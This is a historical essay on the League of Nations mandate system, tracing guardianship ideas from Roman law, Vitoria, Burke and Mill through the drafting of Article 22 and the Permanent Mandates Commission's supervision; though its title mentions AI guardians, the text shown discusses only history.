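# The League of Nations mandate system: guardianship of peoples judged unable to stand alone, and what it suggests about AI guardians

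## The idea of governing a people as its guardian, before 1919

Under the mandate system, the League of Nations, an organisation of states founded after the First World War, placed former German colonies and Ottoman provinces under foreign governments. The system covered fourteen territories in the Middle East, Africa and the Pacific. Britain, France, Belgium, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa governed or advised them. Each of these states was called a "mandatory", and its "mandate" was its commission to act in a territory on the League's behalf. The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, described the inhabitants as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" and gave the mandatories the task of "tutelage", which means governing or advising a people until it can manage its own affairs. Self-government was the promised end, although the Covenant stated this explicitly only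 for the Ottoman territories.

The model for governing a people as its guardian came from private law. P. M. Anker, the official who wrote the League of Nations' *The Mandates System* (1945), explained that mandatories had to behave "like guardians in civil law" towards peoples "regarded as minors". The comparison was nearly four centuries old by 1919. This kind of rule is called trusteeship. Its defenders justify it as benefiting the ruled, and it is meant to be answerable to someone.

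### Guardian and ward in private law

The Roman jurist Servius defined guardianship as "authority and power over a free person", granted to protect someone too young to protect himself. The quotation is from *The Digest or Pandects*, Scott's (1932) translation of the emperor Justinian's compilation of Roman law. The word "free" distinguishes the ward from a slave, and the ward still owned his property.

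The usual ward was a fatherless child below the age of puberty. A father could name the guardian in his will; otherwise the nearest male relative became guardian, or a magistrate appointed someone. According to an entry on Roman *wardship and tutelage*, the guardian managed the ward's property, avoided risk and did not sell land, and his role ended when a girl turned twelve or a boy fourteen. The New Advent article adds that a different officer, the curator, then looked after the young person's interests until the age of twenty-five. Roman women could also have guardians, as the reference article *Tutor* records. This guardianship was based on sex, so reaching a certain age did not end it.

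English law in the eighteenth century was similar. A guardian temporarily had the powers and duties of a father. When the ward came of age, the guardian had to account for everything he had done on the ward's behalf and make good any loss caused by his wilful default or negligence. In eighteenth-century Maryland, a man could take possession of his land at twenty-one, and a woman at sixteen or on marriage. A guardian who refused to give up the land owed treble damages and costs.

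Bentham argued in *Principles of the Civil Code* that children need such an authority because they have strength and passions before they have the experience to regulate them, and they feel the present too much and the future too little. Few people would disagree. Every guardian has been a child, and the incapacity normally passes without anyone having to certify that it has.

### Spain's title to the Americas

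In *The First Relectio*, a public lecture of January 1539, the Dominican friar and theologian Francisco de Vitoria asked by what right Spain ruled the peoples of the Americas. He started with ownership. Defenders of the conquest could cite Aristotle's remark that some people are slaves by nature, and slaves own nothing. Vitoria replied that neither sin nor unbelief takes away a person's property. Immaturity doesn't either, he argued, because a child too young to reason can be wronged, so the child has rights and therefore can own things. He pointed out that a ward's property does not belong to the guardian.

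In any case, he argued, the Indians did have the use of reason, since they had ordered polities, marriage, magistrates, laws, workshops and a system of exchange. If they seemed dull, he attributed this to upbringing, and he added that many peasants at home were little better.

He then rejected the titles to rule that Spaniards commonly claimed, such as that the emperor or the pope was lord of the whole world. He listed others that he thought could be lawful, including the rescue of innocent people from human sacrifice and a majority of the Indians freely choosing the Spanish king as their ruler. Guardianship came last, and he would not commit himself on it: "I dare not affirm it at all, nor do I entirely condemn it."

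The argument is that if the Indians cannot administer a state up to the standard that civil life requires, the Spanish sovereigns might, in the Indians' own interest, take over the administration and appoint governors, or even new lords. If all the Indians really lacked intelligence, the sovereigns would be bound to do so, "just as if the natives were infants". In Vitoria's example, if some accident killed every adult and left only children, the sovereigns could certainly take charge of the children "so long as they were in that condition". The same should then hold for adults whose minds were no better than children's.

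He set one limit, that any such rule must serve the welfare of the Indians and not merely the profit of the Spaniards. He said that all the danger to the soul lay in this point.

The weak point of the guardianship title is its premise that the Indians have no proper laws or magistrates. Vitoria had credited them with both earlier in the same lecture. The evidence for their dullness came from "those who have been among them", and many of those witnesses had a stake in the conquest. Vitoria also didn't name anyone to enforce the limit. He treated the whole question as one of conscience, for the Church to settle, and his scheme gave the Indians no one to complain to.

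### Power over India as a trust

The British politician Edmund Burke added the idea that someone should enforce a guardian's duties. By the 1780s the East India Company, a chartered trading corporation, governed much of India, and Charles James Fox promoted a bill to take that power away from its directors. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, Burke put the Company's subjects at thirty million and its army at sixty thousand men.

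The Company's defenders relied on its charter, for which it had paid. Burke accepted that the charter was valid but argued that, unlike Magna Carta, it created power rather than restraining it. He held that all political power over other people is artificial and reduces the natural equality of mankind, so its holders ought to use it ultimately for the benefit of those under them. He called such powers "in the strictest sense a trust", which meant that the holder must account for them and that the trust ends when he departs substantially from its purpose.

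The Company was accountable to Parliament because Parliament had granted its power. Burke held that Parliament should take that power back only if the matter at stake was important and the abuse was great, habitual and incurable in the Company as it then stood.

Burke's argument doesn't depend on Indians being unfit to rule themselves. He called them a people "for ages civilized and cultivated" and compared their princes with those of Germany, though he took care to set them above the "savages" of the Amazon. His principle also covered Parliament's own authority. The difficulty is that the Company answered to Parliament. If it failed in its trust, power returned to Westminster, and no Indian had a say at any stage. The House of Lords rejected the bill that same month.

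John Stuart Mill, the philosopher, who spent thirty-five years in the Company's service, again made a people's unfitness the main justification for ruling them. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, never for the adult's own good. He excepted children and, for the same reason, societies in which "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", the legal term for being under age. Mill wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if the ruler aimed at their improvement and actually achieved it, but only until they could improve through persuasion and free discussion.

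Mill's standard is a fitness test for deciding whether a people is ready to govern itself. He did not say who should apply it, only that all the nations he was concerned with had passed it long ago.

Mill applied the idea to the British Empire in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought the colonies in America and Australia were ready for representative government and India was "still at a great distance from that state". He considered foreign rule over India legitimate if it did most to help the people towards a higher stage. In his view, rulers who came nowhere near this ideal failed in "the highest moral trust which can devolve upon a nation", and those who did not aim at it were usurpers. He also wrote of a "government of leading-strings", named after the straps that hold up a toddler, and accepted it only as a way of training a people to walk alone.

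Mill disagreed with Burke about accountability. He held that responsibility to the governed is the greatest security for good government, but that responsibility to somebody else "is as likely to produce evil as good". British voters, he thought, knew too little about India to judge its rulers. English settlers had friends and newspapers at home, and used them against officials who tried to protect Indians. When the public did take up an Indian grievance, it was likely to come from a deposed tyrant or a privileged landholder, because such people could reach London and the "silent myriads" could not. In his view, Parliament's control was useful mainly because it forced publicity and discussion.

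Mill's remedy was a permanent body of trained administrators with no duty except to the governed. He thought the East India Company, his former employer, had been such a body before Parliament ended its rule in 1858. By his own principle, this arrangement lacked the best safeguard, because the administrators did not answer to anyone in India. He conceded that real good government was impossible in these conditions and that there was "but a choice of imperfections".

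### Promises without a supervisor

In Africa, the duty of care became a treaty obligation at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. The powers that met there agreed rules for trade and for new claims on the African coast. No African government took part. In Article 6 of the General Act, the powers bound themselves "to watch over the preservation of the native tribes", to care for their "moral and material well-being" and to help suppress slavery. Anker, in his study for the League of Nations, called the order of aims in the preamble significant. Trade and civilisation come first, then the avoidance of disputes over new occupations, and native welfare last.

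He considered the promise weak as law. A second treaty, signed at Brussels in 1890, contained specific and binding rules on the slave trade, spirits and firearms, but the general undertakings on welfare in both treaties were closer to "aspirations". No higher authority existed to hear a claim about them, and nobody had thought of creating a permanent supervisor. *From Colonizers to Guardians* (Forji Amin, 2026) likewise finds that enforcement depended mainly on the colonising powers themselves, so practice varied from one colony to the next. It argues that the General Act, by tying valid claims to effective occupation, also gave colonial expansion a legal justification.

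In the Congo the promise had very little effect. Sir Travers Twiss, a British lawyer paid to defend the Belgian king Leopold II's occupation there, praised Vitoria for vindicating "the right of the oppressed", according to *Defending Empire*, a study of the Salamanca theologians. Leopold's agents took rubber from the Congolese through forced labour, hostage-taking and killing, until foreign protest pushed Belgium into annexing the territory in 1908.

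Some of the missing parts appeared separately elsewhere. Anker's examples include Crete, where regulations of 1897 required the governor to report quarterly to representatives of the great powers, and Morocco, where a conference in 1906 provided for a Swiss officer to inspect the police. The United States occupied Cuba after the war of 1898 and withdrew four years later, though it kept a right to intervene. In 1899 the American Senate announced an intention to prepare the Philippines for local self-government. The following year President William McKinley called the Filipinos "the wards of the nation".

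### A wardship without an end date

McKinley's phrase already had a history in American law. In 1828 and 1829 Georgia's legislature added Cherokee territory to the state's counties and annulled Cherokee laws. Further acts provided for surveying the land, distributing it to Georgians by lottery, and seizing the gold mines. By then the Cherokees had a code of laws, courts, schools and a constitution with three branches of government. They appealed to the president, who answered that he had no power to protect them against Georgia. They then asked the Supreme Court for an injunction.

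In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Cherokees could not bring their suit before it because they were not a foreign state in the sense of the Constitution. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a majority of the judges did accept them as a distinct political society, "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself". But he called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" in "a state of pupilage", whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". He concluded that if the Cherokees had suffered wrongs, the Court was not the tribunal to redress them.

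In private law, a child is a ward because it cannot manage its affairs. The majority found that the Cherokees could manage theirs, but Marshall still likened them to wards, relying on American claims to their territory and on treaties in which the tribes had accepted American protection. If a wardship is not based on incapacity, there is no obvious reason to end it when the ward becomes more capable.

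In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country, but federal troops drove most of the Cherokees west in 1838 and thousands died. Later rulings used the comparison of tribes to wards to justify federal power. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the Court reasoned that because the tribes were weak, the federal government had a duty to protect them, and therefore had authority over them. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), it allowed Congress to override a treaty with the tribes and presumed that Congress had acted in good faith.

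Congress tried to end the relation in 1953, when it adopted a policy of "termination". Over the following years it withdrew federal supervision and services from more than a hundred tribes and bands, many of them unwilling, and much of their land passed out of trust. It later restored the relation with many of these tribes. A law of 1975 lets tribes run federal programmes themselves by contract while the government remains trustee. The government still holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and their members. Tribes can enforce less than the word "trust" suggests. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023) the Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the Navajo treaty of 1868 did not oblige the government to take active steps to secure water for the reservation.

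Termination went wrong over when guardianship should end, a question the comparison with a child does not help answer. A child comes of age on a fixed birthday, which the guardian cannot postpone, and nobody has to judge whether the ward is wise enough. Because a people has no such date, someone must declare it ready, and whoever does so may have an interest in the answer. A guardian who gains from staying has a motive to find the ward unready. Congress in the 1950s had a motive to leave, and partly to save money it declared some tribes ready for termination when they did not want it.

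Neither Vitoria nor Mill said who should decide when a people no longer needed a guardian, and the powers at Berlin set no end to their rule. As Anker explained it, the League's tutelage would last until the peoples concerned were "capable of managing their own affairs", not until a set age or date. In Maryland, a ward could sue a guardian who would not leave for treble damages, but none of these schemes gave a people a comparable remedy.

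## How Article 22 was written and what the three classes of mandate meant

When the peace conference opened in Paris in January 1919, Allied troops occupied Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire, and several Allied governments wanted to annex the land their troops held. Russia's revolutionaries had called for a peace without annexations, and US President Woodrow Wilson had taken up the demand. The compromise was the mandate system, founded by Article 22 of the League's Covenant, and its three classes of territory closely reflect the bargaining.

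### Smuts's plan and the peoples it left out

Jan Smuts, a South African general in the British war cabinet, published the first full outline of the system in December 1918. According to Anker's study for the League of Nations, Smuts proposed that the League should inherit the lands of the collapsed empires in Eastern Europe and the Near East. He thought some of the peoples there could govern themselves with outside help, while others, such as those in Palestine, would need an outside administration for some time.

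Smuts wanted the League to nominate one state to act for it under a written charter, rather than govern anyone directly. He argued that officials from different nations did not work loyally together, and that the inhabitants either became confused or played one nation off against another, producing "paralysis tempered by intrigue". The nominated state would have to trade on equal terms with everyone and raise no troops beyond what internal policing required. The League would keep ultimate control, and the people concerned could appeal to it against a gross breach of the charter.

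Smuts left out Germany's colonies in Africa and the Pacific. He wrote that they were "inhabited by barbarians" who could not possibly govern themselves, and that European ideas of self-determination did not apply to them. His government also wanted German South West Africa, which its troops had conquered in 1915.

Wilson adopted the plan and removed the exception. *The Mandatory Open Door*, Gladstone's study of American policy on the mandates, traces the change through Wilson's drafts of the Covenant. The 10 January draft covered the German colonies, and the 20 January draft forbade anyone to annex them.

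### The bargain of January 1919

The leaders of the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan discussed Germany's colonies on 24 January and quickly agreed not to return them. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, did not object to mandates for Britain. According to the US State Department's *Secretary’s Notes of a Conversation Held in M. Pichon’s Room* (1919), he thought the conditions hardly differed from how the British Empire already ran its colonies. But he asked for exceptions for Australia, South Africa and New Zealand, self-governing dominions that each wanted to keep a colony it had captured.

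William Hughes, the Australian prime minister, claimed New Guinea on grounds of security. It lay 82 miles from the Australian mainland, and he said that any strong power controlling it would control Australia. Smuts claimed South West Africa, which he called a desert that only South Africa could develop. He said that the Germans had done little there except exterminate the natives, and that Boer pastoralists were always looking for uninhabited country to settle. William Massey, New Zealand's prime minister, claimed Samoa, though his own description of the Samoans makes it hard to see why they needed a guardian. He told the meeting that they had never been savages and had long had a form of local government that was enough for their own needs.

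On 28 January, France's colonial minister, Henry Simon, asked for "annexation, pure and simple" in Togoland and the Cameroons. Wilson answered that the League would be a "laughing stock" without real trusteeship over such territories.

Gladstone finds that the annexationists objected most to the "open door", the rule that a mandatory had to give the traders of every League member the same terms as its own. This made it harder to profit from a colony. Wilson had said on 27 January that in South West Africa, apart from the ban on trade preferences, there would be "no administrative difference between his scheme and annexation".

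On 29 January, Smuts brought Wilson's adviser, Edward House, a compromise that Lloyd George had approved. Lloyd George presented it to the other leaders the next morning. The dominions would accept mandates for all the conquered territories if there were three classes of mandate and the open door did not apply in the third. According to the US State Department's *Secretary’s Notes of a Conversation Held at Mr. Pichon’s Room* (1919), he said the first class was for countries such as Arabia, "civilized but not yet organized", where he thought a century might pass before the people could be properly organised. The second was for tropical colonies far from the mandatory, and the third for territories that almost formed part of a neighbouring state.

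Wilson still had doubts. He said that handing a people over for ever and telling them "You never shall have a voice in your future" would contradict the principle of self-determination. He wanted the conference to define how the people under tutelage would express themselves and which body would hear them. Lloyd George replied that this speech filled him with despair, because nothing would ever be settled if each question had to wait for the others. Wilson then accepted the compromise provisionally, until the full plan for the League was ready. The French premier, Georges Clemenceau, obtained one more concession that day, the right to recruit soldiers in France's African mandates.

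### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

The resolution of 30 January became an article of the draft League of Nations Covenant in February, and the conference adopted the final text in April. Article 22 has nine paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 covers territories that the defeated states had lost and whose inhabitants were "not yet able to stand by themselves" under the pressures of modern life. The well-being and development of these peoples form "a sacred trust of civilization", and the Covenant was to contain safeguards for that trust. Being able to stand alone is a fitness test like Mill's, and the drafters did not say how to apply it. In practice, the outcome of the war decided which peoples became wards. Australia already administered Papua, on the same island as German New Guinea, but owed the League no report on it because Papua had never been German. The drafters did not define "well-being"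 or "development" either. Forji Amin argues that the mandatories read "development" in light of the civilising mission they already claimed in their own colonies.

Under paragraph 2, "advanced nations" would exercise the tutelage on the League's behalf if they were willing and were qualified by their resources, experience or geographical position. This wording suited the existing colonial powers and the dominions near the territories. Wilson had originally wanted small states to take on this role.

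Paragraph 3 lists the grounds for grading the territories: the people's stage of development, the geographical situation, economic conditions and "other similar circumstances". Only the first concerns whether the inhabitants could govern themselves.

Paragraph 4 created what officials soon called the A mandates. It applied to "certain communities" of the former Ottoman Empire. The League could provisionally recognise them as independent nations, with a mandatory giving them advice and assistance "until such time as they are able to stand alone". Their wishes had to be "a principal consideration" in choosing the mandatory, but the clause gave them no right to refuse to have one.

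Paragraph 5 deals with "other peoples, especially those of Central Africa", whose territories became the B mandates. The mandatory would govern these territories. It had to guarantee freedom of conscience, suppress the slave trade and other abuses, build no fortifications or bases, and give other League members equal opportunities for trade.

Paragraph 6 covers the C mandates (South West Africa and the Pacific islands), which the mandatory could rule under its own laws as "integral portions of its territory". The reasons given are sparse population, small size, remoteness from "the centres of civilization" and nearness to the mandatory. None of these reasons concerns the inhabitants' abilities, although this class gave the mandatory the most power. The drafters had written the paragraph to fit the territories that the dominions and Japan wanted.

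Paragraph 7 required each mandatory to send the Council an annual report. Under paragraph 8, the Council would define the mandatory's authority wherever League members had not already agreed on it. Paragraph 9 set up a permanent Commission to examine the reports and advise the Council.

Article 22 mentions independence and the inhabitants' wishes only in paragraph 4. Paragraphs 5 and 6 set neither an end to the mandatory's rule nor a goal of self-government. The article also leaves out the right of appeal in Smuts's plan and any answer to Wilson's question of how the wards would make themselves heard.

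### Who received which territory

In the Treaty of Versailles, Germany gave up its colonies to the principal Allied powers, not to the League, so those powers chose the mandatories. On 7 May 1919 Wilson, Clemenceau, Lloyd George and the Italian premier, Vittorio Orlando, met in Versailles and divided up the German colonies. The US State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Held in the Conference Room* (1919) show that the language of duty had changed their calculations little. Orlando said Italy was ready to accept mandates if they were a burden and had a right to share in any advantages. A wartime treaty promised Italy compensation if Britain and France enlarged their African colonies. Arthur Balfour, the British foreign secretary, pointed out that mandates were not, strictly speaking, an enlargement, though he did not press the point.

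Belgium received Ruanda-Urundi that August, and the Allies allocated the Ottoman territories in April 1920. The League counted fourteen mandates, treating Palestine and Transjordan as one mandate and Syria and Lebanon as another.

| Territory | Class | Mandatory | Council's approval of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A | Britain | September 1924, as a treaty |
| Palestine and Transjordan | A | Britain | July 1922, in force September 1923 |
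| Syria and Lebanon | A | France | July 1922, in force September 1923 |
| Tanganyika | B | Britain | July 1922 |
| Ruanda-Urundi | B | Belgium | July 1922 |
| British Cameroons | B | Britain | July 1922 |
| French Cameroons | B | France | July 1922 |
| British Togoland | B | Britain | July 1922 |
| French Togoland | B | France | July 1922 |
| South West Africa | C | South Africa | December 1920 |
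| New Guinea | C | Australia | December 1920 |
| Western Samoa | C | New Zealand | December 1920 |
| Nauru | C | British Empire, with Australia administering | December 1920 |
| Pacific islands north of the equator | C | Japan | December 1920 |

Anker records that the Allied powers submitted drafts of the terms and the Council adopted them with slight amendments, although paragraph 8 suggests that the Council would write them itself. The A and B mandates took longer because the United States, which never joined the League, insisted on seeing the drafts first and negotiated with the mandatories for the same commercial rights as League members.

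### Asking the Syrians

In the spring of 1919, Wilson proposed sending an Allied commission to the Ottoman provinces to ask the inhabitants what they wanted. France and Britain did not send members, so two Americans, the college president Henry Churchill King and the businessman Charles Crane, led it alone. In June and July they travelled through Palestine, Syria and Lebanon, met delegations and collected 1,863 petitions.

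About 80 per cent of the petitions asked for a united Syria, a term that then included Palestine, and nearly three quarters asked for complete independence. More than 60 per cent named the United States as first choice if there had to be a mandatory or outside helper. Fewer than 15 per cent named France. About 72 per cent opposed the Zionist programme for Palestine.

These figures do not amount to a poll, because organisers had circulated printed petitions, many of them identical, and the number from each district was not proportional to its population. King and Crane acknowledged such defects. Many petitions repeated the programme of the General Syrian Congress, an assembly in Damascus that protested against Article 22 for classing Syrians among peoples who needed a mandatory. The congress would accept American assistance for at most twenty years, or British assistance if the Americans refused,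 and it rejected any French role. France had real support among the Maronite Catholics of Lebanon, but the margin against it elsewhere was so wide that better sampling would probably not have reversed the result.

King and Crane recommended that the United States hold the mandate for Syria, with Britain as second choice, and that the Zionist programme be greatly reduced. Their report reached the American delegation in August 1919, but the public did not see it until December 1922, after the Council had approved the mandates.

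Balfour wrote in a memorandum of August 1919 that in Palestine Britain did not propose "even to go through the form of consulting the wishes" of the inhabitants. On 25 April 1920, at San Remo, the Allied Supreme Council assigned Syria to France, and Palestine and Iraq to Britain, broadly following wartime arrangements between the two countries. According to House's diary, as reported by Gladstone, House had told Balfour in 1917 that such agreements were making the region "a breeding place for future war". In July 1920 the French army drove out Faisal, whom the Syrian Congress had proclaimed king. Article 22 required only that the inhabitants' wishes be one principal consideration among others in choosing the mandatory power, but in Syria they had no visible effect on the choice.

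### What each class allowed

The individual mandates turned Article 22 into rules. The comparison below draws on the final mandate for New Guinea, the draft mandates for the B territories, and Anker's chapter for the League of Nations on the principles of the system.

| Subject | A mandates | B mandates | C mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-making | Britain had full powers in Palestine; France had to frame a basic law for Syria and Lebanon that took account of the inhabitants' wishes | Full powers for the mandatory | Full powers, including the right to apply the mandatory's own laws |
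| Land | No common rule; in Palestine, Britain had to encourage Jewish settlement | Respect for native law and custom; official consent before native land passed to outsiders | No clause |
| Forced labour | No clause | Only for essential public works, with adequate pay | Same as B |
| Military use | French troops and a local militia allowed in Syria; volunteer forces for order and defence in Palestine | No bases; local troops only for police and defence, with an exception for France | No bases; military training only for police and local defence |
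| Trade | Equality for all League members | Equality for all League members | No clause |
| Self-government | Local autonomy encouraged; Syria and Lebanon to develop as independent states | No clause | No clause |

The C mandates had almost identical terms. The League of Nations' *Mandate for the German Possessions in the Pacific Ocean* gave Australia "full power of administration and legislation" over New Guinea "as an integral portion of the Commonwealth of Australia". Australia had to promote the inhabitants' material and moral well-being and social progress "to the utmost", admit missionaries from League members, and keep alcohol from the natives. No article required it to prepare them for self-government, educate them or protect their land.

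The B mandates gave more protection, although less than their length suggests. *The Ambassador in France (Wallace) to the Secretary of State* forwarded drafts that allowed native land to pass to Europeans with the consent of "the public authorities". Those authorities were the mandatory's own officials, so the mandatory, which might want the land for its settlers, also decided whether they could have it. The drafts for Togoland and the Cameroons also placed both under the mandatory's laws "as an integral part of his territory", in much the same words as the C mandates. The clearest remaining differences between the B and C mandates were the land rules and the open door.

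France got its exception because Clemenceau demanded it in January 1919. The exception allowed France, in a general war, to use troops raised in Togoland and the Cameroons to defend territory outside them. Young men from these mandates could therefore die in their guardian's wars. Lloyd George had earlier cited this as an example of what a mandate would prevent.

Every mandate allowed a League member to take a dispute over its interpretation to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League's court in The Hague, but the inhabitants could not bring a case themselves. In Tanganyika, a member could also sue on behalf of its own nationals, such as a trader whom the British had refused a concession.

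Palestine fitted its class badly. Paragraph 4 provided for "advice and assistance" to a provisionally independent nation, but the mandate gave Britain full powers of legislation and administration. It also repeated almost all of the Balfour Declaration of November 1917, in which the British government had promised to favour a national home for the Jewish people in Palestine. The mandate required Britain to facilitate Jewish immigration and recognised a Jewish agency to advise the administration. Britain also had to develop self-governing institutions and safeguard the civil and religious rights of all inhabitants.

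About nine in ten inhabitants of Palestine were Arabs at the time, and most of them opposed the Jewish national home. If self-government had come early, an elected Arab majority could have stopped the immigration that Britain had promised to facilitate. While most Arabs opposed the national home and remained the majority, Britain could not fully carry out both duties, and the mandate did not rank them.

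Iraq never had a mandate document. Britain submitted a draft in 1920, the year of a large revolt against its occupation. In November 1921 it told the Council that Iraqis wanted a national government under an Arab ruler, and that a treaty would meet Britain's obligations better than a mandate would. The ruler was Faisal, whom the French had expelled from Damascus and the British had installed in Baghdad. He and Britain concluded the treaty in October 1922, and in September 1924 the Council accepted it and later agreements as giving effect to Article 22. Britain remained answerable to the League, but its relationship with Iraq was now formally a contract between two governments, although Britain was occupying Iraq when they signed it.

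### Who held sovereignty

Neither the Covenant nor the mandates named a sovereign, the holder of final legal authority, for the mandated territories, and each candidate raised a difficulty. The principal Allied powers had received Germany's rights, but they had passed the territories on and kept no part in governing them. Turkey gave up its title in the Treaty of Lausanne of 1923 without naming a recipient. The mandatories governed on the League's behalf and could not change the terms of their mandates without the Council's consent. The League had not chosen the mandatories, and nothing in the texts expressly allowed it to dismiss one. The inhabitants could not exercise sovereign powers, and only those under A mandates had even provisional recognition as nations.

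In *Rex v. Christian* in 1923, South Africa's highest court held that an inhabitant of South West Africa could commit treason against the South African government, which meant that this government held enough sovereignty for the crime to exist. But Arnold McNair, a British judge at the International Court of Justice, wrote in 1950 that sovereignty over a mandated territory was "in abeyance" and would revive when the inhabitants gained independence. Gladstone notes that legal scholars have still not fully settled where sovereignty lay.

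In *Mandates and Empire*, the English writer and former colonial official Leonard Woolf (1920) argued that the question mattered in practice. Imperial powers had treated sovereignty as a right to do as they pleased with their subjects' lives and property, he wrote, and under the mandate system they had no such right. He called the system the opposite of imperialism and said that, "unless the whole thing is a sham", a mandatory was only the League's agent.

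Woolf set conditions for the mandate system's success. Land in Africa should remain the property of native communities, as it largely did in British West Africa, and mandatories should not sell it to Europeans or force anyone to work. In support, he cited figures showing that West African farmers working their own land exported goods worth between ten shillings and about five pounds per head, compared with less than two shillings in British East Africa, where Europeans had taken the best land. He admitted that West Africa was far more fertile, so the comparison shows only that native farming could be productive.

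He also wanted a primary school place for every child. The government of British East Africa, he noted, raised more than £325,000 a year, mainly from Africans, and spent £1,200 on education for nearly three million people. He thought the League should inspect the territories, widen self-government as education spread, and keep the power to revoke a mandate. He wanted it eventually to extend the system to all subject peoples, because he thought it indefensible to govern one African territory for its inhabitants and another for its rulers.

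Few of these conditions reached the final texts. The B mandates allowed Europeans to acquire land with official consent and permitted forced labour on public works. They did not require schooling, and they gave the League no express power to inspect the territories or revoke the mandates. Woolf's pamphlet described only A and B mandates and left out the C class, which gave the mandatory the widest powers.

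On a visit to South West Africa in 1920, Smuts, by then South Africa's prime minister, said that the territory's relation to South Africa under its C mandate was "annexation in all but name". Hansard (1919) records a speaker in the House of Commons who had "no doubt at all" that the territory would become an integral part of South Africa. In January 1919 Wilson had named the trade rule as the only administrative difference between a mandate and annexation, and the C mandates dropped that rule, which supports Smuts's description as far as administration is concerned. But his phrase left out South Africa's legal duties to account for its rule to the Council every year and to get the Council's consent before changing the terms of the mandate.

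## How the Permanent Mandates Commission supervised, from 1921

In August 1920 the Council decided how closely the League should examine the mandatories' annual reports, which Article 22 had not set out. The Council would check whether each mandatory stayed within its powers and used them well, in the interests of the inhabitants. The report it adopted also advised "extreme prudence", so that supervision would not make the mandatories' work harder. The Permanent Mandates Commission first met in Geneva in October 1921 and held its thirty-seventh and last session in 1939.

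### The members and their governments

The Commission started with nine members. The Council chose them for their personal competence, and a majority had to come from states without a mandate. According to Anker's study for the League of Nations, no member could hold a post that made him directly dependent on his government. The rule excluded serving officials and military officers of any country, though not university professors. The Council gave William Rappard, a Swiss professor, an extra seat in December 1924. In 1927 it added a tenth ordinary seat so that Germany, which had joined the League the year before, could have a member.

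The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Eighteenth Session* (1930) list eleven members, four of them from countries that held mandates. Most members over the years were former colonial officials, the historian Susan Pedersen told Shenk in *Booked*, an interview about her book on the Commission. Lord Lugard had governed Hong Kong and Nigeria for Britain, and Martial Merlin had governed French West Africa. D. F. W. van Rees, the Dutch vice-chairman, had been a senior official in the Dutch East Indies. Pierre Orts, a Belgian diplomat, had negotiated the agreement with Britain that gave Belgium Ruanda-Urundi, and then helped to judge how Belgium governed it. The chairman, the Marquis Theodoli, was an Italian politician. Rappard had not been a colonial official, nor had Valentine Dannevig, a Norwegian headmistress, or Leopoldo Palacios, a Spanish academic and social reformer. No one from a mandated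 territory ever sat on the Commission.

Some members took their government's side despite the rule against holding office. In 1925, when the Commission discussed an inquiry in Palestine, Lugard objected that no mandatory could accept one. In June 1930 the acting chairman asked about the "Syrian delegation", a group of nationalists who petitioned the League from abroad. Merlin called them "uprooted Egyptians" before the French government's representative had answered.

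Germany's interests had the opposite effect. Its first member on the Commission, from 1927, was Ludwig Kastl, a former official in German South West Africa who had become a leading spokesman for German industry. Pedersen found that the German Foreign Ministry had given up hope of recovering the colonies for the time being and wanted nobody else to profit from them. It therefore insisted that the mandatories were not sovereign, that trade must stay open and that the territories should become independent as soon as possible. Its officials admitted privately that they would argue differently if they still had colonies. One great power thus had a selfish reason to press for strict supervision.

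Few members expected self-government soon. In the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), another interview, Pedersen says that only Palacios, and possibly the first British member, William Ormsby-Gore, saw the system as a route to self-government. Palacios thought "agitators" would become ordinary politicians once they held office. Most of his colleagues assumed that Africans and Pacific islanders were unfit to rule because of their race, so they had little reason to ask a mandatory power when it planned to leave.

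### From questionnaire to published minutes

The yearly cycle began with a questionnaire. In 1921 the Commission drew up one for the B mandates and another for the C mandates, and the Council asked the mandatories to follow them as far as possible. In both, the Commission asked what measures the mandatory had taken for the "moral, social and material welfare of the natives". A mandatory could answer that by describing only its good intentions, so in its new list of 1926 the Commission also asked roughly how much tax the natives paid and how much the government spent on their education, health and other welfare. Woolf had made the same comparison between taxes and spending for British East Africa.

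The mandatory then wrote its annual report, usually in the order of the questions, and attached the text of new laws. Officials in the Mandates Section, the Commission's permanent staff, collected parliamentary debates, academic studies and newspaper articles to give members some information that the mandatory had not supplied. In 1930, however, the Commission agreed to save money by circulating lists of press articles instead of most of the articles.

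The Commission then questioned the mandatory's "accredited representative", at first usually an official from its capital. After 1924 the Council encouraged governments to send the people who ran the territories. At its June 1930 session, the Commission examined six mandates in two weeks, and all the meetings were private except part of the first. Australia sent a member of parliament, P. E. Coleman, and New Guinea's government anthropologist. France sent its commissioner in Togoland, and Van Rees praised him for a "model organisation and administration" before the questioning began.

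Commission members could ask pointed questions. Julius Ruppel, who had succeeded Kastl, noticed that the courts of Nauru had convicted Chinese workers 442 times in a year, although only 1,099 Chinese lived on the island. Coleman replied that most offences were minor, such as petty theft and breaches of sanitary rules. Ruppel also asked whether people on Nauru could appeal to Australia's High Court. Coleman did not know but assumed they could.

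Van Rees asked why the Lebanese government had replaced elected councils with appointed committees in 26 of 129 municipalities. Robert de Caix, representing France, answered that the motive was not political and that the councils had failed in their purpose. The Commission then moved on because it had no other witness to ask.

Once the representative had withdrawn, the members drafted their observations for the Council. They kept direct criticism for serious cases, and a request for more information was often a discreet rebuke. The representative saw the draft and could attach comments. The Council usually adopted the Commission's conclusions and asked the mandatory to act on them. The Council could act fairly quickly. The Commission's autumn session of 1929 ended on 26 November, and the Council dealt with the report on 13 January 1930. The League published the observations, the representative's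 comments and the minutes, which eventually ran to about 8,000 pages. The Assembly, in which every member state had a vote, could also debate the mandates each year, usually on a Norwegian proposal.

### Counting the inhabitants

Rappard argued in 1925 that the number of wards who fell ill and died was the best evidence of whether a mandatory looked after them. If a people was dying out, he said, the mandatory was sacrificing that people's welfare. The 1921 questionnaires already included questions about births, marriages, deaths and migration. The 1926 list also included a question about whether population figures came from a census or an estimate, and a request for comparisons over five or ten years.

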